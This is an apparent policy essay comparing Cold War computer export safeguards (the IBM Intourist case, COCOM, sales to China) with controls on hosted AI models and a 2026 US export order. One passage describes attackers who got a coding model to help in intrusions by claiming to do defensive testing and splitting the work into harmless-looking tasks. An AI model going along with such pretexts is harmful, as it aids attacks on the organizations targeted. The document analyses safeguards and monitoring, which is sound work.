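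Intourist wanted a system that could handle 11 million travelers a year by 1978 and track rooms in 500 hotels and seats on trains and in theaters. IBM proposed two linked processors, one to take bookings and the other to produce reports and serve as a backup. It would start with a smaller processor and later install one or two of a larger model rated at 43 million bits a second, over the 32 million ceiling.

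The task force worried that Soviet staff could use the system's spare capacity for other work. A booking system has to cope with its busiest hour, so much of its power is idle the rest of the time. Staff could also separate the two processors, running the bookings on the smaller one and using the larger for other work at least half the time.

The task force looked for a way to make the processors useless for weapons design. Such work depends on floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, but a booking system does not need it. IBM thought it could disable the feature for about $50,000. But IBM built every processor in the series with all its options and activated only those the customer had chosen, so Soviet engineers could restore the arithmetic by reloading a small control program, obtained from another installation, and slightly changing the wiring.

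The change would also have made Intourist's processors unlike any others, so IBM's routine updates might no longer work on them. Slowing down the larger processor would have required rewriting software, at an estimated cost of $3 million. The task force found no practical way to modify the processors.

The task force had more success with storage. IBM planned to supply 48 disk drives. They were two generations ahead of any the Soviets were known to make, and they were easy to carry off and connect to another computer. Some of the files were duplicates that made retrieval faster, so the task force recommended starting with 24 drives and supplying more only when Intourist could demonstrate a need.

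Intourist would have to sign a statement promising to use the equipment only for civilian work, not to pass it on without American permission, and to tell IBM if anything important changed.

**Resident engineers and inspections.** IBM staff would stay on site for at least three years after the first large processor was working, and longer if Intourist was not yet using at least 75 percent of the system's time for its own business. Western IBM representatives could enter at any time and read the documentation for any running program. After the resident staff left, IBM would visit monthly.

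**Usage logs.** Every month, Intourist would send the US Embassy in Moscow a report for each processor, countersigned by IBM. The report would divide the processor's hours among bookings, maintenance, software development and idle time, and give the number of hours IBM staff were present. The figures had to come from accounting software in IBM's operating system, which Intourist could not modify without permission.

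If the US government thought Intourist had not properly accounted for more than 25 percent of the running time, it could demand more information and ask IBM to monitor the computer more closely. A processor that ran around the clock for 30 days could therefore have 180 unexplained hours before this clause applied, though the government could act sooner if it had other grounds for suspicion. IBM also had to explain what the computer was doing if its staff were away for more than 25 percent of the time. To avoid that, staff would have to be present for 126 hours a week, more than three people working 40-hour weeks could cover.

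After a year's warranty, IBM would keep no more than four months' worth of spares at the site, and it would take back every major part it replaced. The United States could order IBM to withdraw its staff and stop supplying parts, maintenance, training and software if Intourist broke the terms, or if Washington reasonably suspected a significant diversion and got no satisfactory explanation. The threat was real but would take effect slowly, because the computer would keep working until something broke that the remaining spares could not fix.

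Other conditions limited what Soviet staff could learn. IBM would train no more than six system programmers, teach them only what they needed to run the installation, and delay the training until the system was nearly in full use.

The task force thought these measures could be "reasonably effective" in detecting and deterring military use, but it had no way to prevent use by the KGB, the Soviet security service. Since 1961 the KGB had received a daily machine-made list of the tourists who had arrived the day before, and it had officers and informants throughout Intourist. A computer that recorded where each traveler slept, ate and went to the theater would help the KGB even if Intourist used it exactly as promised, and no log could show whether a clerk was looking up a hotel booking for the KGB.

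The task force also warned that safeguards only made diversion less likely, so the total risk grew with every installation that relied on them. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5 percent chance of hiding a serious diversion, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The task force left the decision on Intourist to its political superiors, but Ellsworth told the commerce secretary that he had "serious doubts" about approving the sale.

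### What China would accept

Safeguards also required the buyer's consent, and China objected to foreign inspectors. Gong describes two cases from the mid-1970s with different outcomes.

In February 1975 the American company Burroughs planned to sell a B-7700 computer to a Chinese state importer. The machine had many possible uses, including hydraulic engineering and metallurgy, so American officials wanted strict safeguards at the site. The Chinese would not agree. In September the secretaries of commerce, state and defense, sitting as the Export Administration Review Board, rejected the sale because the computer was too advanced.

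Control Data's Cyber 172 was about as sophisticated, but its buyer wanted it only to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. Control Data's French subsidiary and a French oil firm had signed a $6.7 million contract for it in 1974, and the French government pressed Washington to approve it. The Chinese importer declined to give details of the use and user, and the State Department accepted a letter with most of the information instead of the usual formal statement.

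In March 1976 the Commerce Department asked for restrictions on the computer's use for at least three years after installation. Control Data proposed to station one technician at the site for 18 months, with possible visits afterwards. The importer agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access.

President Ford's administration accepted this in October. In a White House memorandum in the CIA file, it admitted that the terms did not meet the 1974 safeguards rules. It justified an exception on the grounds that the sale served American foreign policy and, with the agreed conditions, would not add significantly to China's military strength. It added that the case set no precedent. The computer reached China in September 1979.

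For Intourist, the task force had wanted several years of resident staff with free access to the Soviet site, while China got a powerful computer with one technician whose access it could limit. China's narrow purpose helped, since a seismic data center was more credible than a general-purpose installation. But Washington also wanted better relations with Beijing, and its ally France wanted the sale. The strength of a safeguard therefore depended partly on how much the seller wanted to please the buyer.

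In January 1979 President Carter suggested another solution to the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, a long-term lease of an advanced computer instead of a sale. Deng found this acceptable. The supplier still owns a leased computer, but the lease does not ensure its recovery if the customer refuses to return it.

### A computer that only the supplier could run

The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million Control Data computer, for a weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. According to Time, the company offered to have its own technicians look after the machine and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. This did not reassure Defense Department scientists. American military and intelligence agencies were using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, decipher codes and analyze reports on Russian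 submarines.

Carter at first favored the sale, but his administration refused the license in 1977. The refusal makes sense even if the alarm would have worked, because the computer would still have been in Moscow after the alarm alerted Washington to a diversion.

*Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) describes a stricter version of Control Data's offer. The American manufacturer's technicians ran the supercomputer in a separate, secure building that the purchaser could not enter, and the purchaser received only the results. This made it much harder to study the machine, carry parts away or run a secret program at night. But the technicians still had to judge what a program was for, and a simulation of flowing gas might help design either an engine or a weapon.

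Arquilla noted that the Clinton administration's 1995 policy did not require these precautions even for the most advanced machines. It said only that officials might ask for additional safeguards on sales above a certain performance level.

A group of American and Russian computer specialists, including Ivan Sofronov, head of computational mathematics at the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, had already objected to complete control for a different reason. In *High-Performance Computing*, written for a joint meeting in December 1992, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) argued that "iron-clad" control over a computer center gives the buyer no chance to show good faith. If American technicians approve and run every job, years without a violation may prove only that the technicians were competent, not what the buyer would do without them.

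The group proposed to build trust through small steps, accepting that each would carry some risk. Russia was probably more willing to prevent diversion than the Soviet Union had been, but less able to, because central authority had broken down.

Their paper also discussed a limit that would not need a technician. Buyers could build powerful computers by connecting boards full of transputers, which were microprocessors designed to work together. A manufacturer could prevent this by ending the communication links before they reached the edge of the board. Each board could still do a modest amount of parallel computing.

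Their point about good faith is persuasive if the seller hopes to relax the controls eventually. It is less persuasive if the seller only wants to prevent one dangerous use, because a buyer who plans to cheat later also has good reason to behave well at the start.

### From the closed computer room to hosted access

Hosted access to an AI model is much like the arrangement Arquilla described, except that the computer never leaves the supplier's premises. The question of who may use it remains. American officials were already discussing "domestic safeguards on supercomputers" in August 1985, according to *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (Platt, 1985).

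| Safeguard on an exported computer | Counterpart for a hosted model | What gets easier | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer disk drives or disabled functions | Blocked requests and versions for different customers | The developer can change a limit after the sale | Users can look for wording that gets past it |
| Signed statement from a named user | Identity and ownership checks | Software can check many applicants quickly | Millions of users, some with false identities |
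| Resident engineers | Automated monitoring and human reviewers | They can watch at all hours | Harmless and harmful requests can look the same |
| Monthly log of hours | Records of individual requests | They can include the content of the work | There is far more to read, much of it private |
| Withholding spare parts | Closing an account | Access can end in minutes | The user keeps earlier answers and may open another account |

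AI developers have screened customers by both identity and ownership. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. One person's document could verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that were more than 50 percent owned by companies in China or other countries it did not serve, wherever the customer was based.

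OpenAI's check helps establish who is responsible for an account, and Anthropic's rule is about who controls a company. Neither establishes what the customer will do with the model or the nationality of every user. Anthropic would have needed to know users' nationalities to apply the June 2026 order selectively. IBM, by contrast, would have known which organization occupied the building in Moscow.

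Tiered access, such as Anthropic offering Fable 5 for general use alongside Mythos 5, is the AI equivalent of limiting a computer's configuration. A developer can block a request from the public and allow it from a hospital or a security company without building a separate machine for each, which IBM could not do cheaply with Intourist's processors.

A safeguard on a model may leave the underlying ability in place, just as IBM left floating-point arithmetic in processors whose owners had not ordered it. Soviet engineers could reach the hardware, and although users of a hosted model cannot, they may find a jailbreak. Unlike IBM, the developer can fix the weakness on its own servers, which immediately gives every customer the corrected version.

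Monitoring the use of an AI model is much more detailed than monitoring a single computer center was, but also much harder. Intourist's log would have listed hours by type of work. A developer can examine the requests themselves, but it has to pick out dangerous users from a huge number of ordinary ones. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 intend harm. A system that catches 99 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 990 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged user in eleven would be dangerous, so closing every flagged account would mostly penalize harmless users.

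Human reviewers could not always tell harmful use from permitted use either. A company may ask a model to find flaws in its code so it can fix them, and an attacker can use the same answer to break in. As in the Intourist case, the harmful use consists of the same operations as the permitted one.

Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told the model they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and closed accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. Monitoring therefore worked, but only after the attackers had received useful help.

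Closing an account takes effect faster than withholding spare parts. Intourist might have kept its computer running on the four-month stock of parts at the site, while a hosted customer can lose the model in the middle of a job. This speed makes safeguards more credible, but it also means that a sudden decision by a company or its government can leave an honest customer, such as a hospital that has built its work around the model, with no reserve to fall back on.

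Ending a user's access to a hosted model does not recover what the model has already supplied. In the closed computer room, the buyer of a weather calculation received a forecast, which was of little use a week later. A hosted model's user may receive a working program or instructions for finding software flaws, and can keep using them after losing access. A rival can also collect the model's answers and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

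Hosted access partly answers the objection about good faith. A developer can give a customer a little more freedom, monitor how the customer uses it, and easily withdraw it. Supplying another 24 disk drives to Moscow would have been much harder to reverse. But the customer has to let an American company see its requests, which is closer supervision than China would accept in 1976, so a foreign ministry might reasonably prefer to run a weaker model on its own computers.

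### When the weights leave

None of these safeguards works once a developer has released a model's weights or someone has stolen them. For copies outside its control, the developer cannot log requests, close accounts, or correct weaknesses.

Suppliers kept more influence over exported computers than developers keep over model weights they have released. In the late 1990s, IBM tried to recall computers that had reached Russia through a foreign reseller. The reseller would not cooperate, and IBM ended the relationship (Acronym Institute, 1998). IBM failed to get the machines back, but they still had a physical location and would eventually need repairs, unlike weights, which do not wear out.

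## Keeping allies in the arrangement

The conditions proposed for the Intourist computers would have had little effect if a French or Japanese company had been free to sell the agency something similar without those conditions. COCOM existed to prevent such sales. But no treaty bound its members, so each government needed its own reasons to keep refusing sales that its companies wanted.

### American aid

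At first the main reason was money. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* compares American aid to Western Europe with Western Europe's trade with the East, counting exports and imports together:

| Year | US aid ($ billion) | Trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
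| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In 1949 American aid to the allies was worth more than three times their trade with the Soviet bloc, and the trade did not overtake the aid until 1955. The totals probably understate how much more an ally stood to lose than gain by defying Washington, because the embargo covered only part of the trade and a country gained only the profit on what it sold. But by 1955 more than three quarters of the aid was military, and cutting it would have weakened armies that the United States was counting on against the Soviet Union. This made the threat to cut aid harder to believe.

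The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off American aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but the United States never did so. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because the allies had mostly complied or because American officials had preferred to avoid a confrontation. The State Department also published yearly details of what the allies had shipped, and the publicity may have deterred some sales.

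Allies still depended on the United States in other ways after the aid ended. In 1973 a West German company, Kraftwerk Union, was preparing to build a nuclear power plant for the Soviet Union at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in COCOM in January 1975, and the West Germans feared that Washington might stop selling them enriched uranium. In March 1976 the West German government announced that the project was dead. It blamed a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin, so the fear of losing uranium may not have affected the decision, but there was much speculation in Europe that American objections were the real reason. Some also suspected Washington of protecting Westinghouse, an American reactor builder that wanted the same business.

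### What the allies said in 1979

By the late 1970s aid no longer held COCOM together, yet its members showed little enthusiasm for ending it. To find out why, the Office's researchers talked to officials and executives in West Germany, France and Japan. The sample was not representative, but the answers were fairly uniform.

West German officials considered COCOM necessary. Nobody in Bonn questioned the embargo on military technology, and some officials thought that without COCOM the Japanese, who lived further from the Soviet army in Europe, would be less careful about what they sold to the Soviet bloc. The West Germans complained mostly about the United States, saying that it took too long over licenses, that its agencies seemed uncoordinated, and that its criteria were unclear.

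French officials were more hostile in public than in private. Some called COCOM a relic of the Cold War and wanted general guidelines that each government could apply itself, instead of detailed technical discussions. "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter," one official said. Other members named France as the most frequent violator. The French denied this and pointed to Britain. Still, most of the French officials thought COCOM worked rather well for an unofficial body, and one called it useful as a brake on technology transfer.

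**Japan** had joined when it depended on American aid and protection, but it also had its own reasons to stay. It had a territorial dispute with the Soviet Union and was trying to treat Moscow and Beijing even-handedly. If either asked for ships or machinery with an obvious military use, Japanese officials could blame the COCOM list for their refusal. No strong political group was campaigning to leave. But Japanese firms now competed with American ones in large computers, and the researchers thought Tokyo might come to see American objections as commercially motivated, though they found it too early to predict a break.

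Officials and executives in Europe and Japan, when asked whether things would be different without COCOM, generally answered "yes, but not much". That was probably true of arms, which their governments would have controlled anyway, but less true of dual-use goods such as computers, on which the European governments would probably have relaxed their controls.

Companies also had an interest in holding their rivals to the same rules. West German and French officials both said that firms watched foreign competitors for illegal sales, and the French officials thought this a better deterrent than COCOM itself. This monitoring cost governments little, but a firm that discovers a rival's illegal sale can copy it instead of reporting it. Toshiba Machine did so after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar machine tools.

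### Quarrels with Washington

Because the American list was longer than COCOM's, European and Japanese companies could sell some goods that American companies could not. American executives complained that the Soviets still got the technology and the United States lost the sale. In April 1969 the State Department argued that easing American restrictions on China to COCOM's level would let American firms compete there and remove a source of friction with allies, according to Gong's history of computer sales to China.

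The United States also tried to persuade its allies to adopt controls as strict as its own. When it asked them in the 1970s to control know-how, they replied that their laws covered only equipment.

An earlier embargo that only some allies followed had mainly hurt the ally that cooperated most. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop exports of the wide steel pipe that the Soviet Union needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It knew that Britain would refuse in COCOM, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany, over which Washington had the most influence, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also sold similar pipe. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline about a year late and expanded its own pipe production.

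Re-export control caused a different kind of resentment. Under American law, the Commerce Department kept its authority over American goods and technology after they left the country. A French company that wanted to resell an American component had to apply to Washington for a new license, just as an American company would.

In 1971 the British firm John Brown Engineering wanted to sell China gas turbines that used General Electric parts and know-how. The British government had to ask Washington for a license. The Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time, and the firm signed a £3.5 million contract that December. Even when re-export control worked well, as it did here, a British company needed American permission for a sale that its own government supported. The French complained that Washington could use such licenses to delay French exports while American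 multinationals sold to communist countries through subsidiaries in Europe.

In 1978 Japan disputed a United States request for COCOM to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 computer to a factory in Shenyang, China. It said the application was Japan's to make, because IBM Japan had assembled the machine and its main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany, which had had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, agreed. The United States withdrew its request in September, Japan submitted one, and COCOM approved it. Although nobody had objected to China having the computer, IBM did not ship it until March 1980.

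The dispute over using licenses to punish Soviet conduct did the most to make the United States look unreliable. In July 1978, the month a Soviet court tried the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a license to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind in April 1979, but that was too late for Sperry-Univac, and the contract eventually went to a French firm.

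The refusal did not keep TASS from getting a computer, since France could supply one. It expressed disapproval of the trial at an American company's expense, and the reversal nine months later weakened that message. West German officials found the two decisions bewildering and said that licenses should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. The French criticized the refusal even though one of their companies had profited from it. Some Europeans suspected a commercial trick in which Washington held up a license until foreign competitors lost interest and then granted it. The outcome makes that unlikely in this case, but an unexplained reversal was bound to encourage such suspicions.

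After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States punished Poland and the Soviet Union with sanctions, which it extended to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Carter's refusal had cost one American company a sale, but now the United States was trying to make its allies' companies bear the losses from a policy their governments opposed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher: "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to fulfill their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

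### Competing for China

Sales to China strained relations among the members in a different way, because most of them wanted the same customer. Gong used government archives to trace computer sales there from 1968 to 1980 and found that the members competed for the market while cooperating in COCOM to open it.

Competition for sales to China was intense. In 1972 a Japanese computer company suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take computers to Beijing as souvenirs. His government liked the idea but could not get COCOM's approval. The next year 349 British companies exhibited in Beijing, and British officials assured the Chinese that they would face few export controls. The French sold China a tracking instrument for missiles through a Swiss subsidiary, bypassing COCOM. In 1974 the French and Canadian subsidiaries of the American company Control Data bid against each other to sell China the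 same computer for oil exploration.

China encouraged this. Its trade ministry preferred to buy from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. In 1978 it also planned to exploit the conflict between the American government and American companies, which wanted the business.

Member governments loosened the controls together in COCOM, the committee that was supposed to enforce them, largely because its decisions had to be unanimous. A government that wanted to approve a computer sale needed every other member's consent, so it had a reason to approve their sales too. In April 1980, while the members were discussing easier terms for China, the French delegate asked the Americans to release three French requests they had been holding up. A relaxation agreed in COCOM also applied to every member, so no government had to worry that its own companies would be the only ones still bound.

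The members had begun by loosening the special restrictions on China, known as the China differential. In December 1971 Japan proposed abolishing the working group that administered them. Canada supported the proposal, and the other members agreed the next month. By March 1975 only computers were still under the differential.

The preference then reversed in China's favor. By August 1979 Belgium had informally suggested treating China better than the Soviet Union, and American officials were considering it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States formally proposed the change in March 1980, and the members accepted it in principle that spring. In 1982 Washington and Tokyo agreed to let China buy two computers powerful enough to help develop nuclear weapons, one from IBM and one from Hitachi.

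Gong sees this as evidence that trade in dual-use technology can bring rival blocs together. Her documents show that the allies kept up the pressure, but also suggest that American strategy decided the outcome. Japan and Britain had argued for looser computer controls in 1968 and mostly failed. The largest changes came after Washington decided it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union.

West German officials warned in 1979 that special treatment for China might destroy COCOM. The committee survived for another 14 years, but the United States had already done some damage to its procedures. In February 1979, Washington adopted a policy of asking allies to discuss sensitive sales to China with it privately, at the highest political level, and to avoid raising special arrangements in COCOM. The Japanese government complained that Britain and the United States were putting diplomacy ahead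 of the committee's procedures, but resigned itself to following the two countries' lead.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

The members' shared fear faded as the Soviet bloc collapsed. In 1990 they cut the industrial list and began writing the shorter core list, which they completed in 1991. These cuts removed many of the goods they had been quarreling over. But shortening the list could not give the members a new reason for the embargo after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and COCOM closed in March 1994.

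COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members and no named target, though most members at first had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind. Russia, once COCOM's main target, is a member, while China is not. Members keep a common list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Britain can object to a French computer sale but can no longer block it, as it could under COCOM.

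Members still have to agree on changes to the list, however, so Russia could block them as its relations with the West got worse. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it has obstructed updates, sold sensitive goods to unstable destinations, and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. Wassenaar still requires unanimity to add new controls, as COCOM did, but its members can no longer veto each other's sales. This is a bad combination for a technology that changes every few months. The United States has instead built its chip controls on China through its own rules and separate deals with governments such as the Netherlands and Japan.

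### Allies as customers

Far fewer countries make leading AI models than made good computers in the 1970s. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. If Washington refuses someone a frontier model, no French or Japanese company can supply an equivalent, as a French company did for TASS. With hardly any allied sellers, coordination should be much easier.

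The June 2026 order also treated allies differently. COCOM's members were fellow sellers who embargoed other countries, but this order applied to the allies themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's letter as requiring a license for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of Anthropic's two models. The wording resembles the old re-export controls, but those governed what a British company did with American parts it already owned, while this order took away a service that allied companies were using.

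The order applied equally to the other six G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy) despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). G7 leaders met in Evian, France, within days of the order. Anthropic had previously let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier version of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Some foreign defenders had therefore already worked with a Mythos model when their governments learned that Washington could withdraw access.

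Within a day, Europeans were calling the shutdown a "wake-up call" (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). The European Commission warned that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). European and Canadian leaders worried that projects could lose their models to arbitrary American rules, according to Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). President Macron said publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

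These complaints do not all have the same remedy. The Commission objected to a rule that separated Americans from everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski want exemptions for allies, which would also discriminate, though in Europe's favor. Washington's exceptions of 26 June did not help most allied users, who had to wait until July.

The United States had already divided its allies into groups before the 2026 order. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. Some of the countries subject to the limits were also allies, and they objected. COCOM's governments had also disagreed over who could buy, but they debated the question together, whereas the United States wrote both the 2025 rule and the 2026 order by itself.

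Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this dependence is now a security problem. Defenders increasingly need frontier models to find and fix weaknesses, and a foreign government can cut off their access in days. Attackers can use open-weight models or sign up for ordinary accounts under false pretenses. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its enemies kept nearly equivalent ones.

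They do not think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend that governments keep copies of open-weight models on computers they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and negotiate guaranteed access to closed models. They also recommend that important organizations use at least two independent suppliers.

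They acknowledge that their argument relies heavily on one interruption of less than three weeks. They also say most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, so losing a frontier model would not leave a well-run network defenseless. The danger they describe is mostly in the future, but data centers take so long to build that a government would have to start before the danger arrives.

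They compare allies' reliance on American AI to their reliance on GPS. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay for independence even from a supplier they trust, but weaker evidence that they can achieve it in AI, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months.

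### The appeal of Chinese weights

The cheapest way to guard against a US cutoff is often to use a Chinese model. Once a company has downloaded the weights, no government can remotely switch them off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the June order drew attention to this advantage. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana marketed its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls".

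Models take a long time to train, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of such releases. The two writers also report that on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain much of it. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they may not be typical of banks or ministries. Still, the figures show that customers who want to leave American suppliers have alternatives.

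Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. Countries that do this depend less on Washington but still partly depend on others. Beijing cannot recall weights they have already downloaded, but Chinese companies could keep their next models closed, and China has drafted its own model controls. These countries also need a lot of hardware to run the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, and those chips may well be American.

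In July 2026 the United States was also reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. An association writing for 179 technology founders and companies urged the administration to keep the models available to American developers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if Washington restricted both access to its own closed models and its allies' use of Chinese ones, it could control both a dependent country's main supplier and its fallback.

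### Acting alone

The case for ignoring allies is stronger for models than it was for computers. In July 2026, no open-weight model could match the leading American ones at the hardest cyberattacks the British and American institutes tested. A government that wanted to withhold that ability did not need French consent, because France had no equivalent to sell. It could act within hours, without first explaining an unpatched jailbreak to 16 other governments.

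The allies also have few quick ways to retaliate. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get a large AI campus. This dependence gives Washington something like the leverage it had over Western Europe in 1949, although today's customers are paying for what they get.

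Those payments limit how often Washington can use that leverage. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models. Only days before the order, Anthropic had filed plans to sell shares to the public, according to the German broadcaster DW. In the Cold War, a refused license usually cost a company one sale. An order that makes every foreign customer look for a second supplier could cost much more, and the loss would continue after the government lifted the order.

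The administration was also undermining the program President Trump had created in July 2025 to sell allies packages of American chips, models and software. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order showed the strategy behind the program no longer mattered to decision makers. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, thought that the order might be a one-off and that the program still had advantages, but that companies would need backup plans. Customers could want protection against another shutdown even if they did not expect one.

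The satellite industry provides some evidence that export controls can hurt a country's own suppliers in the long term. After the United States restricted satellite technology exports, its companies' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and foreign manufacturers began designing products without American parts. Other causes may have contributed. For routine work, AI customers can switch suppliers more easily than satellite builders can, but not yet for tasks that only the best models can do.

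Even with a near-monopoly on models, the United States depends on foreign companies for the advanced chips used to build them. The Dutch company ASML leads in the machines that print these chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. Washington needs both companies' cooperation to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to its restrictions only "under significant duress". Those restrictions limit how quickly Chinese developers can catch up. If Washington offends the Dutch over access to models and they cooperate less on chipmaking machines, the United States could lose more of its lead than it gained by restricting models on its own.

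A brief, sudden shutdown may therefore make sense when a model poses an urgent danger and no substitute exists. But it is a poor standing policy, because the American lead is only about three months and the suspicion a shutdown creates could last for years, as the memory of the 1962 pipe embargo did.

### What governments have done together

Lind and Mastanduno advise against creating a new COCOM. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some governments might refuse to join if they had to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. They might also fear retaliation, since China supplies most of the world's gallium, graphite and other critical minerals.

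This objection is weaker for models than for chips. South Korea would lose much by refusing to sell chips to China, but it has no leading closed model to withhold. Washington would instead need its help checking who is using American models in Korea. In return, Seoul could ask for published criteria, a warning before any shutdown, and continued access for its hospitals and cyber defenders. China might still object, but Korean companies would not give up a large export market.

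The G7 leaders, who met in Evian just after one member had cut off the other six, did not get that far. A draft of their statement, quoted by The Edge Singapore, promised to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks arising from AI", particularly in finance.

Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely on testing. In July they jointly assessed Kimi K3, only six weeks after British users had lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Britain had no frontier model to offer, but it did have skilled evaluators, which may be a better basis for a bargain than threatening to build a rival. The joint test gave both governments shared evidence of what a foreign model could do, which COCOM's members often lacked when they argued about computers. It did not commit either government to restrict anything. The two institutes published their results four days before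 Moonshot was due to release the weights, so defenders had a little time to prepare, but neither government gained a way to stop the release.

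## Finding and stopping evasion

A buyer that cannot get a license may try to get the item without one. The Soviet bloc evaded COCOM's controls this way on a large scale, and Chinese companies now face similar accusations over chips and models.

### How the Soviet bloc got Western technology

The cheapest way for the Soviet Union to acquire Western technology was to read about it. Soviet institutes legally subscribed to Western technical journals, ordered patents and government research reports, and sent engineers to trade fairs. The Soviets also bought equipment openly. In 1972 the United States licensed the sale of more than 160 precision grinding machines for miniature ball bearings, and critics later argued that bearings made on these machines had improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

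COCOM's members relied on paperwork to stop allied buyers from passing on controlled goods. The importer's government certified that a machine would not leave the country without permission, and its customs service could later confirm that the machine had arrived. This worked only if the importer was honest. A trader acting for Moscow could set up a company in California or Munich, order the machine for a plausible local customer, and send it on through Austria or Switzerland under a false description. The manufacturer often believed it had made an ordinary local sale.

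Front companies could not buy military secrets, so the intelligence services paid people for them. Between 1978 and 1981 William Bell, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, sold documents on radar and missiles to Marian Zacharski for about $110,000. Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer, also worked for a Polish-owned machinery company in the United States, which gave him an ordinary reason to know engineers.

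The Military-Industrial Commission in Moscow coordinated the effort. Ministries that built weapons told it what they needed, and it divided the requests among the KGB, military intelligence, the foreign trade ministry and other collectors. The KGB's share went to Directorate T, its department for scientific and technical intelligence, which had officers in Soviet embassies. East European intelligence services also helped.

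### Farewell and the 75 percent

Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in Directorate T who began giving its papers to French counterintelligence in early 1981. The French called him Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. Vetrov had supplied about 4,000 documents by February 1982, when Soviet police arrested him for a killing unrelated to his spying. In 1983, France expelled 47 Soviet officials.

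According to the documents, the commission issued 3,617 collection tasks in 1980, and its agencies completed 1,085 of them, or 30 percent, within the year. About three fifths of the information came from American sources.

Because Washington had lists of what Moscow wanted, it could also supply faulty versions. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the plan, later wrote that the CIA had supplied flawed chips, turbines and designs. There is much weaker evidence for the popular story that sabotaged software blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982.

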